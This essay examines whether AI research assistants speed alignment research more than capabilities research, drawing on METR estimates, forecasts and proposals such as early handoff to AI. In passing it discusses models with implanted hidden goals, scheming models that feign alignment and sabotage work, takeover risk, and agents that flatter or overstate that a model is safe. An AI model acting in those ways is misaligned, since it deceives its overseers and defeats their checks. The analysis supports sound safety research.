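# Training AI research assistants to help alignment research more than capabilities research

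## What does it mean to train a research assistant toward alignment work?

An AI research assistant is an AI model that does part of the work of AI research, either in conversation with a researcher or as an agent that runs code and experiments by itself. It can help with both capabilities research and alignment research. Capabilities research mainly makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Alignment research, which is part of the wider field of safety research, aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Because AI models now speed up the development of their successors, some researchers propose making them relatively better at alignment research than at capabilities research, or more willing to do it.

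Suppose a developer asks a model to speed up a pretraining pipeline, the software that runs the first and largest stage of a new model's training. The developer also asks it to find out whether another model is pursuing a goal it doesn't admit to when asked. The daily work is much the same for both jobs, since each involves reading code, running experiments, and writing up results.

Researchers can judge the pipeline job by timing it. Data Science Dojo, summarising Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, reported that in a similar job the model made the training of a smaller AI model run 69.61 times faster. This is a checkable task because researchers can score the result reliably and with little effort by running a program. The search for a hidden goal is harder to score, since an auditor who finds nothing may have missed something. *Building and evaluating alignment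 auditing agents* treats this difficulty as one of the main obstacles to this kind of work. One way around it is a game in which one team builds a model with a known flaw and another team tries to uncover it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, with implanted behaviours that the models do not disclose, such as a hidden loyalty. They also built an AI agent that investigates the models with a set of tools. When nobody has implanted a flaw in a model, researchers have no known answer to check an auditor's findings against.

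The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described safeguards that limit Claude's help with developing frontier language models, and gave building pretraining pipelines as an example of such work.

### From text predictor to research assistant

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. It picks up facts, programming languages and the conventions of scientific writing, including those of any alignment research in the collection. The pretrained model continues a text well but does not reliably do what a user asks.

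Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a program, another model or a person. To turn the trained model into an agent, engineers connect it to tools (a code editor, a machine for running experiments, a search engine) and let it work in a loop, where each step uses the results of the previous one.

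The later stages of training can change a model a great deal with few resources compared with pretraining. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a family of models the company made by fine-tuning pretrained models such as GPT-3 with human feedback. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a pretrained model 100 times larger, although the fine-tuning took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. These figures make it plausible that a developer could steer an existing model toward one field without building a new one. It is harder to know whether gains aimed at one field would stay in that field.

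### Speedups and the differential

The speedup of a kind of research is how many times faster it goes with the assistant than without it. Write S for the speedup of alignment research and C for the speedup of capabilities research. The differential is their ratio:

D = S / C

A value above 1 favours alignment research, and a value below 1 favours capabilities research.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Leike, then at OpenAI, expected AI to take over research one type of task at a time, with people moving to the tasks that remain. He thought AI would have to do 99% or 99.9% of tasks before output rose tenfold, a hundredfold or a thousandfold. The last few tasks matter so much because, if the assistant instantly does tasks that used to take a share *f* of researchers' time, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times faster. Automating half of the work gives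 a speedup of 2, three quarters gives 4, and 99% gives 100. Real speedups will be lower, because people spend time checking the assistant's output and waiting for experiments to finish.

Now suppose an assistant does half of the work of alignment research and three quarters of the work of capabilities research, so that S = 2 and C = 4. Alignment researchers work twice as fast as before, but D is 0.5. If a dangerous capability is eight years of unassisted research away, alignment researchers without the assistant have eight years to prepare for it. With the assistant, the capability arrives after two years. In that time, alignment researchers working at double speed do four years' worth of work, which is half of what they would have done without the assistant before the capability arrived.

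In general, a capability that is *K* years away without assistance arrives after *K*/C years. By then alignment researchers have done S × *K*/C years' worth of work, which equals D × *K*. So a study that measured only S could not show that an assistant improves matters, however large S was. If alignment research was too slow to begin with, D has to be greater than 1, and how much greater depends on how far behind the field starts.

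D also depends on who uses the assistant and for what. A model that is very good at working on pretraining pipelines adds nothing to C if nobody can use it for that work.

### Where the proposal comes from

The general idea is older than language models. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that governments probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He called for *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for example, that means promoting vaccines and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons. Nielsen (2024) quotes the passage in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* and points out that Bostrom included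 superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, partly because it would shorten the dangerous period before defences against nanotechnology were ready. Nielsen suspects that few people would include it today.

The plan to automate alignment research also grew out of a fear that human researchers could not finish the job by themselves. In its 2022 document, OpenAI made training AI systems to do alignment research one of the three pillars of its approach. It reasoned that people can judge alignment research more easily than they can produce it, and that an assistant needs human-level ability only in the relevant domains, so a "narrower" system would do. OpenAI also acknowledged that the plan could fail because the least capable model that could help might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. Leike called the target an "alignment MVP", short for minimal viable product. Carlsmith,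 in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, uses the term for AI that does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He argues that such AI is worth wanting because the work may be vast and the time short, while human researchers are slow and scarce.

These arguments support a large S but don't guarantee a D above 1. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes Leike's 2022 admission that a system close in design to the alignment MVP might accelerate AI progress more than alignment progress, because most of the time spent on empirical alignment research goes to work that resembles ordinary machine-learning research. Leike answered that machine-learning research would probably be automated anyway, in which case an alignment assistant would not change the overall pace. The critique disputes this answer and predicts that product incentives will push companies to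 use a powerful research tool to speed up everything.

In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Abram Demski (2024) argued that making language models comparatively more useful for safety work than for capabilities work should itself be a safety priority, both for publicly available models and for those inside the leading companies. The argument started from personal experience. When Demski asked a model for code, the result might be junk, but a few rounds of correction would make it run. But when Demski brought up technical safety research ("I just get garbage"), the model agreed enthusiastically and summarised Demski's points without adding anything.

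Demski weighed several explanations. There is much less text on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment than there is code, and the subject may be harder. Some colleagues responded that a model able to do this work would already be able to kill everyone. Demski found this unconvincing, because people with that outlook would have said the same of programming a few years earlier. The remedies in the essay include better data, richer feedback from experts, and pairing safety researchers with engineers who build tools for them. Demski wanted the tools to serve researchers who have an approach to alignment other than having AI accelerate alignment work, and did not want an "automated alignment researcher" as the end point. A team with no other approach can lose sight of what it is accelerating.

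Demski acknowledged that the evidence is thin. It consists of one researcher's impressions, mostly of versions of Claude before Claude 3, and includes no systematic experiments. A commenter pointed out that many people who work on safety spend much of their time on normal machine learning and mathematics, where the models of the time did less badly.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, widened the proposal from alignment research to any application of AI that helps people handle catastrophic risks, such as automated safety research, forecasting tools, automated negotiation and screening for dangerous pathogens. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that the market will build most valuable applications before long, and that deliberate effort may bring some forward by only weeks or months. They think this can be enough, because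 when AI progresses quickly, a few months can decide whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it is meant to meet. They suggest speeding up these applications by collecting specialised data (including the working notes that researchers normally throw away), defining good ways to score the relevant tasks, building software around existing models, persuading those who control computing power to use it for the chosen applications, and removing practical obstacles to their use.

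Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains why it favors speeding up beneficial AI applications over slowing down harmful ones. Nearly everyone can support speeding up beneficial applications, and one group can do it without anyone's permission, whereas if one developer holds back, a competitor may just go ahead. The paper also considers the objection that automating one kind of research may help automate others and so speed up AI progress generally. It treats this as a downside to be weighed against the benefit of having the application early. This is sensible, but it makes the case for automated alignment research depend on the size of the two effects, which is an empirical question. The downside is probably larger for an assistant that runs machine-learning experiments than for a negotiation tool, which is peripheral to AI development.

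OpenAI's old aim has become partly real. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures of language models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents read the literature, devised training methods and tested them. They reduced all ten failures, and on the seven for which experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after a first test, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. More important for the differential, Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks, so every attempt received a score. Their result is encouraging about S on checkable tasks, but they did not measure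 C.

### What counts as alignment research?

Calculating D requires sorting research into alignment and capabilities, and researchers disagree about how to do that. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, which rewards a model based on people's judgments of its answers. OpenAI developed it as an alignment technique, and it makes models follow instructions better. It also made them far more useful, and people preferred a small model trained this way to one 100 times its size.

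Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, treats this as one case of a general difficulty in separating alignment research from capabilities research. Techniques for supervising work that people can't judge unaided can both catch misbehaviour and produce better training data. Methods for looking inside a model help researchers both to inspect it and to get more capable behaviour out of it. Great discoveries tend to be useful in several fields, and nobody knows beforehand which fields those will be. Even where the effects are clear, alignment researchers disagree about which are good. Eliezer Yudkowsky regards most existing research as useless or harmful, while Paul Christiano has defended the development of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ngo also thinks most machine-learning research fits neither category, since it improves performance in some narrow domain and is unlikely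 to generalise much further.

So Ngo gives up on sorting research by its effects and proposes two criteria that concern how it proceeds. One is a focus on the worst case. Most machine-learning research tries to improve a model's average performance, whereas alignment researchers mainly want to prevent the worst misbehaviour, which may be very rare and may appear only when a model expects to escape detection. The other criterion is a scientific approach of a particular sort, one that tries to understand the cognition inside a model and does not stop at describing its behaviour. Together they give a grid, here with a short gloss on each of Ngo's examples:

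| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling (bigger models, more data) | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs designed to cause failure) |
| **Science of behaviour** | Optimisation science (how training algorithms work) | Scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot easily judge) | AI control (preventing harm even from a misaligned model) |
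| **Science of cognition** | Concept-based interpretability (finding human concepts inside a model) | Mechanistic interpretability (working out a model's internal computations) | Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) |

Ngo classes research near the bottom right corner as alignment research and research near the top left as capabilities research, with a spectrum in between. Ngo admits that the exact placings are subjective. A reviewer of the post accepted the direction of both criteria but added that research which meets them often helps capabilities too. The reviewer said that shallower and more fragile methods are often enough to advance capabilities but are unlikely to be enough to solve alignment.

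Two careful people could study the same assistant and report quite different differentials because they define alignment research differently. If one of them counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, they will measure S largely on ordinary machine-learning engineering and find it close to C, since the daily work is nearly the same. If the other counts only research in Ngo's bottom right corner, they will measure S on the sort of work where Demski got garbage.

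Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, raises a deeper objection, which no definition can remove. Critch argues that advances in alignment almost always shorten timelines, the time left until very powerful AI exists. Companies need to make AI systems do what someone wants in order to ship products sooner and build better tools for their own developers, so they use these advances almost at once. One of Critch's examples is an obedient model that serves as a coding assistant to people who are building something unsafe. Critch concludes that the value of a result depends on who receives it and what they do with it, not that alignment research is bad. Nor does Critch think shorter timelines are always bad, since arriving earlier might, for instance, avoid a stockpile of computing power that a later system could suddenly exploit.

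If Critch is right, D overstates how much an assistant favors alignment, because some of the extra alignment research also speeds up capabilities research. How much will vary by project. A better way of training models to follow instructions goes straight into the next product, while a proof that a certain kind of audit can miss hidden goals probably does not. The differential is therefore a rough measure, clearest for jobs as different as the pipeline and the audit. Nielsen's advice about protective technologies in general, that independent people should keep re-evaluating what belongs on which side, seems right for the differential too.

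Researchers and developers have proposed four ways to raise D. Curated training data would raise S by giving a model more and better examples of alignment research than ordinary text contains. Reinforcement learning on safety tasks would raise S through practice, with a grader scoring the model's attempts. Refusing capabilities requests would lower C, whether the model declines them or a safeguard passes them to a weaker model. Developers' rules for internal use would determine how much of a model's work goes to alignment research and how soon capabilities teams may use the model.

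## Do today's assistants speed up capabilities research more than alignment research?

Today's assistants probably do speed up capabilities research more, but no published study appears to have measured both speedups with the same method. Outside evaluators have worked hard to estimate C, the speedup of capabilities research, and their best estimate for one leading company is now near 2. The evidence on S, the speedup of alignment research, is mainly individual researchers' guesses and some results on tasks that a program can score. Any estimate of D therefore has to combine different kinds of evidence.

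### How to measure the differential

The cheaper way is to give an assistant two sets of tasks, one from alignment research and one from capabilities research, that take skilled people equally long. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, estimates how long an expert needs for each task and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. An evaluator could fit one curve to alignment tasks and another to capabilities tasks. A model with a horizon of 20 hours on the capabilities tasks and 5 hours on the alignment tasks would be better at capabilities research, though the horizons would not directly show how much it speeds up either kind of research.

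Matching tasks by human time can be unreliable because the time estimates may be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend over time hardly changed, because an error that affects every model alike mostly cancels out when models are compared. It would not cancel out between two sets of tasks if, for example, the evaluator had timed experts on the capabilities tasks but guessed the times for the alignment tasks.

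The comparison also depends on which alignment tasks it includes. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues for more benchmarks made of safety tasks with a numerical score, such as auditing games and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Such benchmarks already exist for capabilities research. But frmsaul acknowledges that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and that some questions are hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. An evaluator who matched 100 checkable alignment tasks with 100 checkable capabilities tasks might find the assistant equally good at both, but this result wouldn't account for how much of each field such tasks make up.

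Trials with people capture more, because they include the time people lose to checking and correcting the assistant's work. Researchers bring their own tasks, and the evaluator randomly decides which ones they may use the assistant for, then compares how long the tasks take. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a trial METR ran in 2025 of developers working with and without AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* summarizes the result as a 19% slowdown. Assistants have improved so much since then that the figure is only of historical interest. This is a problem with trials in general, since they are slow and the tools change while they run.

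To estimate D from trials, an evaluator would have to run the same trial with alignment researchers and capabilities researchers. Even then, time is a fair measure only if the work is equally good, which is hard to establish for something like an audit. Trials of tasks that last a few hours or days also miss the harm from a badly chosen research direction, which may take months to show.

A developer who trains a model on alignment tasks can also measure how much the training improves its capabilities work. *Spillover* is the gain on capabilities tasks divided by the gain on alignment tasks. Suppose training raises a model's success rate from 30% to 50% on alignment tasks and from 40% to 54% on capabilities tasks. The gains are 20 and 14 percentage points, so spillover is 14/20 = 0.7. A spillover of 0 would mean that the training didn't improve capabilities work, and a spillover above 1 would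 mean that it helped capabilities research more than alignment research.

D can fall even when spillover is below 1. As a crude approximation, treat the success rate as the share of the work that the assistant takes over, so that each speedup is 1/(1 − success rate). In the example, S rises from 1.43 to 2 and C from 1.67 to 2.17, so D rises from 0.86 to 0.92. If the success rate on capabilities tasks instead rises from 80% to 94%, spillover is still 0.7, but C rises from 5 to almost 17 and D falls from 0.29 to 0.12. A model that is already strong at capabilities work has little room to improve there, but each extra point adds much more to the speedup. Studies of spillover therefore need to report the model's initial success rates. They also need many tasks, because with 100 of each kind, chance could easily produce the difference between a 14-point gain and a 20-point gain.

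### A forecast for ten research areas

In 2026 a contributor to the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment, spent about a week forecasting which areas of research AI would speed up tenfold first. Earlier forecasts had mostly treated AI research as a single field, but this one covered five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research. The safety areas were interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight, AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities. The capabilities areas were pretraining algorithms, post-training methods (used in the later stages of training), data generation, agent scaffolding (the software that turns a model into an agent) and the efficiency of training and running models.

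The forecaster scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that AI can speed the area up more easily. The scores combine the forecaster's own judgement, after skimming papers and AI-written reports on the daily work in each area, with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The forecaster's judgement counted for 5/3 as much as the models' ratings. The weights of the factors are also judgements. Averaging the published scores over the five areas on each side gives this:

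| Factor | A high score means that... | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback quality | success is easy to verify | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Compute or labour | progress depends more on labour than on computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Insight or engineering | the work is mostly engineering and routine | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Task length | tasks are short | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
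| Economic incentive | companies want to automate the area | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Scheming risk | a misaligned assistant is unlikely to sabotage the work | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Data availability | there are many papers and much code to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

The weighted averages are 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities. Agent scaffolding (7.35) and efficiency (7.09) score highest, and alignment theory scores lowest (4.04). Pretraining algorithms are the exception among the capabilities areas. They score 5.37, below three of the safety areas, because testing them takes so much computing power. The forecaster concluded that most areas of capabilities research would reach a tenfold speedup before most areas of safety research, but warned that the result is sensitive to the weights. The scores are ratings of how easily AI can help, so dividing one average by the other does not give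 D.

The forecast depends on two large judgements: that feedback quality favours capabilities research, and that compute favours safety research. Without the feedback quality factor, the average scores are nearly tied, at 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities. Without the compute factor, they are 4.0 and 7.3. Later evidence bears on the compute judgement. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic without being held back by a shortage of computing power, though Davidson still thinks a shortage may slow progress later. The forecast may therefore have been too favourable to safety research, at least for the near term.

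In the comments, one critic objected that assistants may not scheme at all, in which case that factor should not count against safety research. The forecaster replied, correctly, that the conclusion holds without it (5.4 against 6.3). The critic's better objection was about measurement. Capabilities researchers have to check whether a new model is more capable than the last one. Once models succeed at most tasks that take a week, testing them on anything harder takes a very long time, so researchers have to find quick substitutes. Efficiency work avoids this problem because the model's abilities stay the same, and pretraining researchers can use a good substitute, which is how well the model predicts text. In other capabilities work, the critic expected researchers to lose some of their advantage in feedback over safety researchers, who have always had to use substitutes because nobody can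 give an AI enough power to take over and then watch what it does.

I find this plausible as a prediction about a later stage, though companies have strong reasons to pay for good substitutes. Another commenter proposed an eighth factor, whether an area can use large quantities of mediocre work. Mediocre ideas for pretraining are probably not worth much, even in bulk, but a large set of examples in which an attacker hides a flaw in code is useful for AI control, even if the tricks would fool only amateurs. The forecaster agreed and added that tests for dangerous capabilities benefit in the same way.

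### Speedups inside the companies

The most thorough estimate of C comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4.

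This isn't quite C. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would put AI's part at a factor of about 1.8. But Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI assistance would give a higher number. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence also involves tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, with the stated aim of keeping it from speeding up other developers.

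Anthropic has considered whether its models double the pace of its AI progress and whether they can replace its researchers, and its answer to the second question is a firm no. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the model to be well below its human researchers and engineers, and found the model's effect on the pace of research in line with current trends.

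It is less clear whether AI has doubled the pace of research. In a public document in August, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The later system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Evidently, a company can nearly double its pace of research with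 models that are far from able to replace its staff.

Staff surveys and code output are easier to measure but harder to interpret. Anthropic has surveyed its staff about how much faster they work, and an earlier system card gave a median speedup of 2x and a mean above 3x for heavy users. METR (2026) reviewed a later survey in Anthropic's February risk report and considered it weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions, its framing, and people's difficulty in judging speedups accurately. Kwa has tried to infer researchers' speedup from code output, but others at METR dispute the modelling assumptions.

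In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures how long the agents run, not what they achieve. OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of activity.

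A November update from OpenAI broke results down by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. Improving inference software is capabilities work, and the agents mostly failed at it even though the software's speed is easy to measure. Checking training runs, which they did well, serves both alignment and capabilities research.

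### What safety researchers report

Researchers' estimates of S range from about 1.5 to 10. One detailed account, *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, is by an interpretability researcher whose team was developing a way to break a network's parameters into simpler parts. The team spent most of its time repeatedly training toy models under many settings, studying the results, and adjusting the method. Agents could do much of this, with people reviewing the most interesting results. The researcher put the recent speedup at 1.5 to 2, expected better tools to raise it to 3 to 5 within another 6 to 12 months even if models stopped improving, and thought somewhat stronger models that would still be safe could raise it to 10.

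Two months later the researcher lowered the estimate for better tools to between 1.5 and 2. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Experiments that had taken less than an hour now took more than three, the results were less clear, and more of the work was thinking hard about what to try. So the expected speedup fell by more than half while the agenda stayed the same and the assistants, if anything, got better. Anyone who measured S at a convenient moment in a project could be badly misled. Another researcher commented that people do waste a ridiculous amount of time on mindless work, but that this work isn't very easy to automate.

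The guess of 5 to 10 times comes from a separate forum discussion, where one participant thought that agents able to do machine-learning tasks of about a week, but without interesting ideas of their own, could plausibly speed up safety work that much if they were cheap and fast enough. A critic replied that more than 90% of the work would have to consist of such tasks, because people also spend time explaining jobs to agents, catching their mistakes, and studying experiments in detail to learn from them. The critic's arithmetic is about right. Even if people spent no time on those things, agents would have to take over 90% of the work for a speedup of 10, and 80% for a speedup of 5.

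This reflected a disagreement about what alignment research is. The participant who made the estimate believed that a lot of ordinary machine-learning research, done well, could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from perhaps 50% to 5%. The critic believed that alignment requires people to deeply understand intelligence and agency, and that agents without ideas would contribute little to that. Both could be right about how much agents sped up the work they had in mind. But neither was estimating D, and the same agents would presumably be just as useful to someone building a more capable model.

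### The nearest thing to a comparison

METR's report of 20 November 2026 at least compares different kinds of research work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research and found that these are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take people far longer than its original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Models are still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

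Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems as one of the judgement tasks, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its data on AI progress. The three measures that had accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers.

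Designing evaluations and judging arguments are a large part of alignment research, though capabilities researchers need good evaluations too. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates empirical alignment research, which is designing and running experiments, from conceptual research, which includes designing benchmarks and metrics. Cotton-Barratt expects the automated capabilities researchers that companies are building to be good at empirical alignment research too. D may therefore be close to 1 for empirical work.

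But alignment research probably involves more conceptual work than capabilities research, which is enough to lower D. Suppose an assistant makes all empirical work four times as fast but doesn't speed up conceptual work. If conceptual work takes up half of an alignment researcher's time and a fifth of a capabilities researcher's, S is 1.6 and C is 2.5. D is then 0.64, even though the assistant is equally good at alignment and capabilities experiments.

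## Are there skills that help alignment research much more than capabilities research?

If conceptual work is what keeps D low, then skill at conceptual work is the natural thing to train. Some conceptual skills probably help alignment research more than capabilities research, most clearly philosophy. But the skills that would speed up the most alignment work are also useful for building more capable models. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that greatly improved one of these skills and showed that it helped capabilities work much less than alignment work.

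A skill that both fields use can still raise D. Suppose a developer takes the earlier example of an assistant that speeds up only empirical work and trains it until conceptual work goes twice as fast in both fields. S rises from 1.6 to 2.7, C from 2.5 to 3.3 and D from 0.64 to 0.8. D rises only because alignment researchers spend more of their time on conceptual work. But capabilities research also becomes a third faster, and D stays below 1 until the assistant speeds up conceptual work more than experiments.

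### What each field would use the skills for

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if nobody has access to the true answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether people have free will is a conceptual question, but whether a chemical causes cancer isn't, because experiments can answer it. Many subjects include both kinds of question. For example, researchers can prove that a set of voting rules is inconsistent, but they have to argue about whether a rule captures what people mean by fairness.

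Experiments can settle only some questions in alignment research. An experiment can show whether an auditing agent finds a loyalty that researchers implanted in a model, but whether an implanted loyalty resembles one that arises by accident in training is largely a matter of argument. Capabilities researchers also face conceptual questions when they choose a direction or interpret an odd result, but they usually find out before long whether they were right, because they can measure whether the next model is better. Better conceptual reasoning would save them some failed experiments, while alignment researchers often have no experiment that could show their reasoning was wrong.

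Philosophy is the part of conceptual reasoning that is least useful for capabilities research. Alignment researchers need it to work out, for example, what counts as manipulation when the manipulator is far smarter than the person it is talking to. Making a pretraining pipeline run faster doesn't require answering such questions. But most alignment researchers spend little time on philosophy too, so even a large improvement in AI systems' skill at philosophy might barely change S today. That skill would matter more if AI systems had to settle philosophical questions without people.

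Strategic judgement, the ability to make good decisions when the stakes are high and feedback is slow or absent, looks like a weak way to raise D. A safety team might use it to decide whether to delay a model, but a capabilities team also needs it to decide how to allocate a year's computing power, and its company would pay well for the help.

Wei Dai (2026), in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, wants AI to be strategically competent for a different reason. Such an AI might realise that letting AI systems build ever better successors is too dangerous, because it isn't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to build them safely. It could then help people arrange a pause. Dai had previously hoped to make AI systems better at philosophy but came to think this might be too hard. Strategy also offers little feedback, but Dai thinks it has a clearer aim and builds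 on lower-level strategic skills that are easier to train.

Dai warns that the plan would backfire if the AI were misaligned, because better strategy would help it take over. Commenters on the proposal objected that plenty of people already believe building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the power to coordinate the world, and that a company could train its models until they stopped giving accurate assessments of the risk. Another suggestion, from a separate discussion, was to build tools that improve the strategic judgement of groups of people, which might carry less of the takeover risk. None of this depends much on D. Dai's plan would succeed if the AI's advice led people to stop, even if the same AI had sped up capabilities research until then.

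Calibrated honesty about weak results is partly a skill and partly a disposition. An assistant is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. Suppose an agent spends a week looking for a hidden goal in a model and finds nothing. Its report is useful if it explains what kinds of goal the search would have missed, but dangerous if it simply declares the model safe. Capabilities researchers also lose time to agents that exaggerate, but they can catch many exaggerations quickly by running a benchmark or timing the code. Honesty therefore probably saves alignment researchers more time. It is especially important given the tendency Demski complained about, which is to produce agreeable text with no substance.

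### The case for an early handoff

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, makes the most developed argument for developing such skills sooner. It mainly considers a developer that has little time, perhaps because a less careful rival is close behind. That developer's best remaining option may be to hand over to AI systems virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, along with dealing with outside threats and making the strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Stastny think a rushed handoff would be hugely risky and would much rather have more time.

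The models would need to be able to automate AI research, which companies are pursuing anyway, and also to handle messy conceptual work, anticipate safety problems, make good decisions in areas with poor feedback and weigh evidence soundly. The essay calls this a suitable capability profile. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest aiming for the level of top human experts in safety research. The first models needn't be perfect, because they would spend much of their effort on improving the alignment and judgement of the next generation, which would do the same in turn. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this is possible, but they don't know how good the first generation has to be.

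Greenblatt and Stastny want to hand over to models only slightly more capable than the job requires. Their main fear is scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing other ends. After a handoff, people no longer check most of the work, so a scheming model could do enormous damage. The two think smarter models are more likely to scheme undetected, especially if those models can reason at length without writing anything down. People can also judge a weaker model's work more easily during training and restrain the model more easily before the handoff, and anyone who steals it gains less.

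A more capable model would finish sooner, but Greenblatt and Stastny mostly dismiss this advantage, because a model no smarter than top experts might already run more than 30 times faster than a person. They think it hardly matters whether the AI works 20 or 500 times faster after a handoff, since people would need at least a few months to make any handoff safe. But the difference matters more for larger jobs. At 20 times human speed, a year of work takes less than three weeks, while 25 years of work takes 15 months. Greenblatt and Stastny's better answer for the larger job is that the first models can themselves decide whether to build a smarter successor and hand over to it, after studying the question for longer than people could.

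An early handoff is possible only if a fairly weak model already has the skills that safety work needs. If conceptual reasoning is the last of these skills to arrive, developers have to wait for it while their models' other capabilities grow. So Greenblatt and Stastny want AI to become able to fully automate safety work earlier relative to more dangerous milestones. This would give the AI more time to work before the dangers arrive and let developers use models that are less able to hide misalignment. It would also help in the case, which they consider unlikely, where an AI could take over before any AI can do all the safety work. Their goal concerns the order of events, whereas D compares speeds, but making safety skills grow faster than other skills would help with both.

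They are wary of making models more useful in general, because succeeding would clearly speed up AI progress. They prefer narrower training, for example in philosophical skill and good judgement. They would also consider making a model vastly better than people at a few things, such as the kinds of proof that a mathematical approach to safety needs. Some other ability would soon become the bottleneck, but the work would go faster until then.

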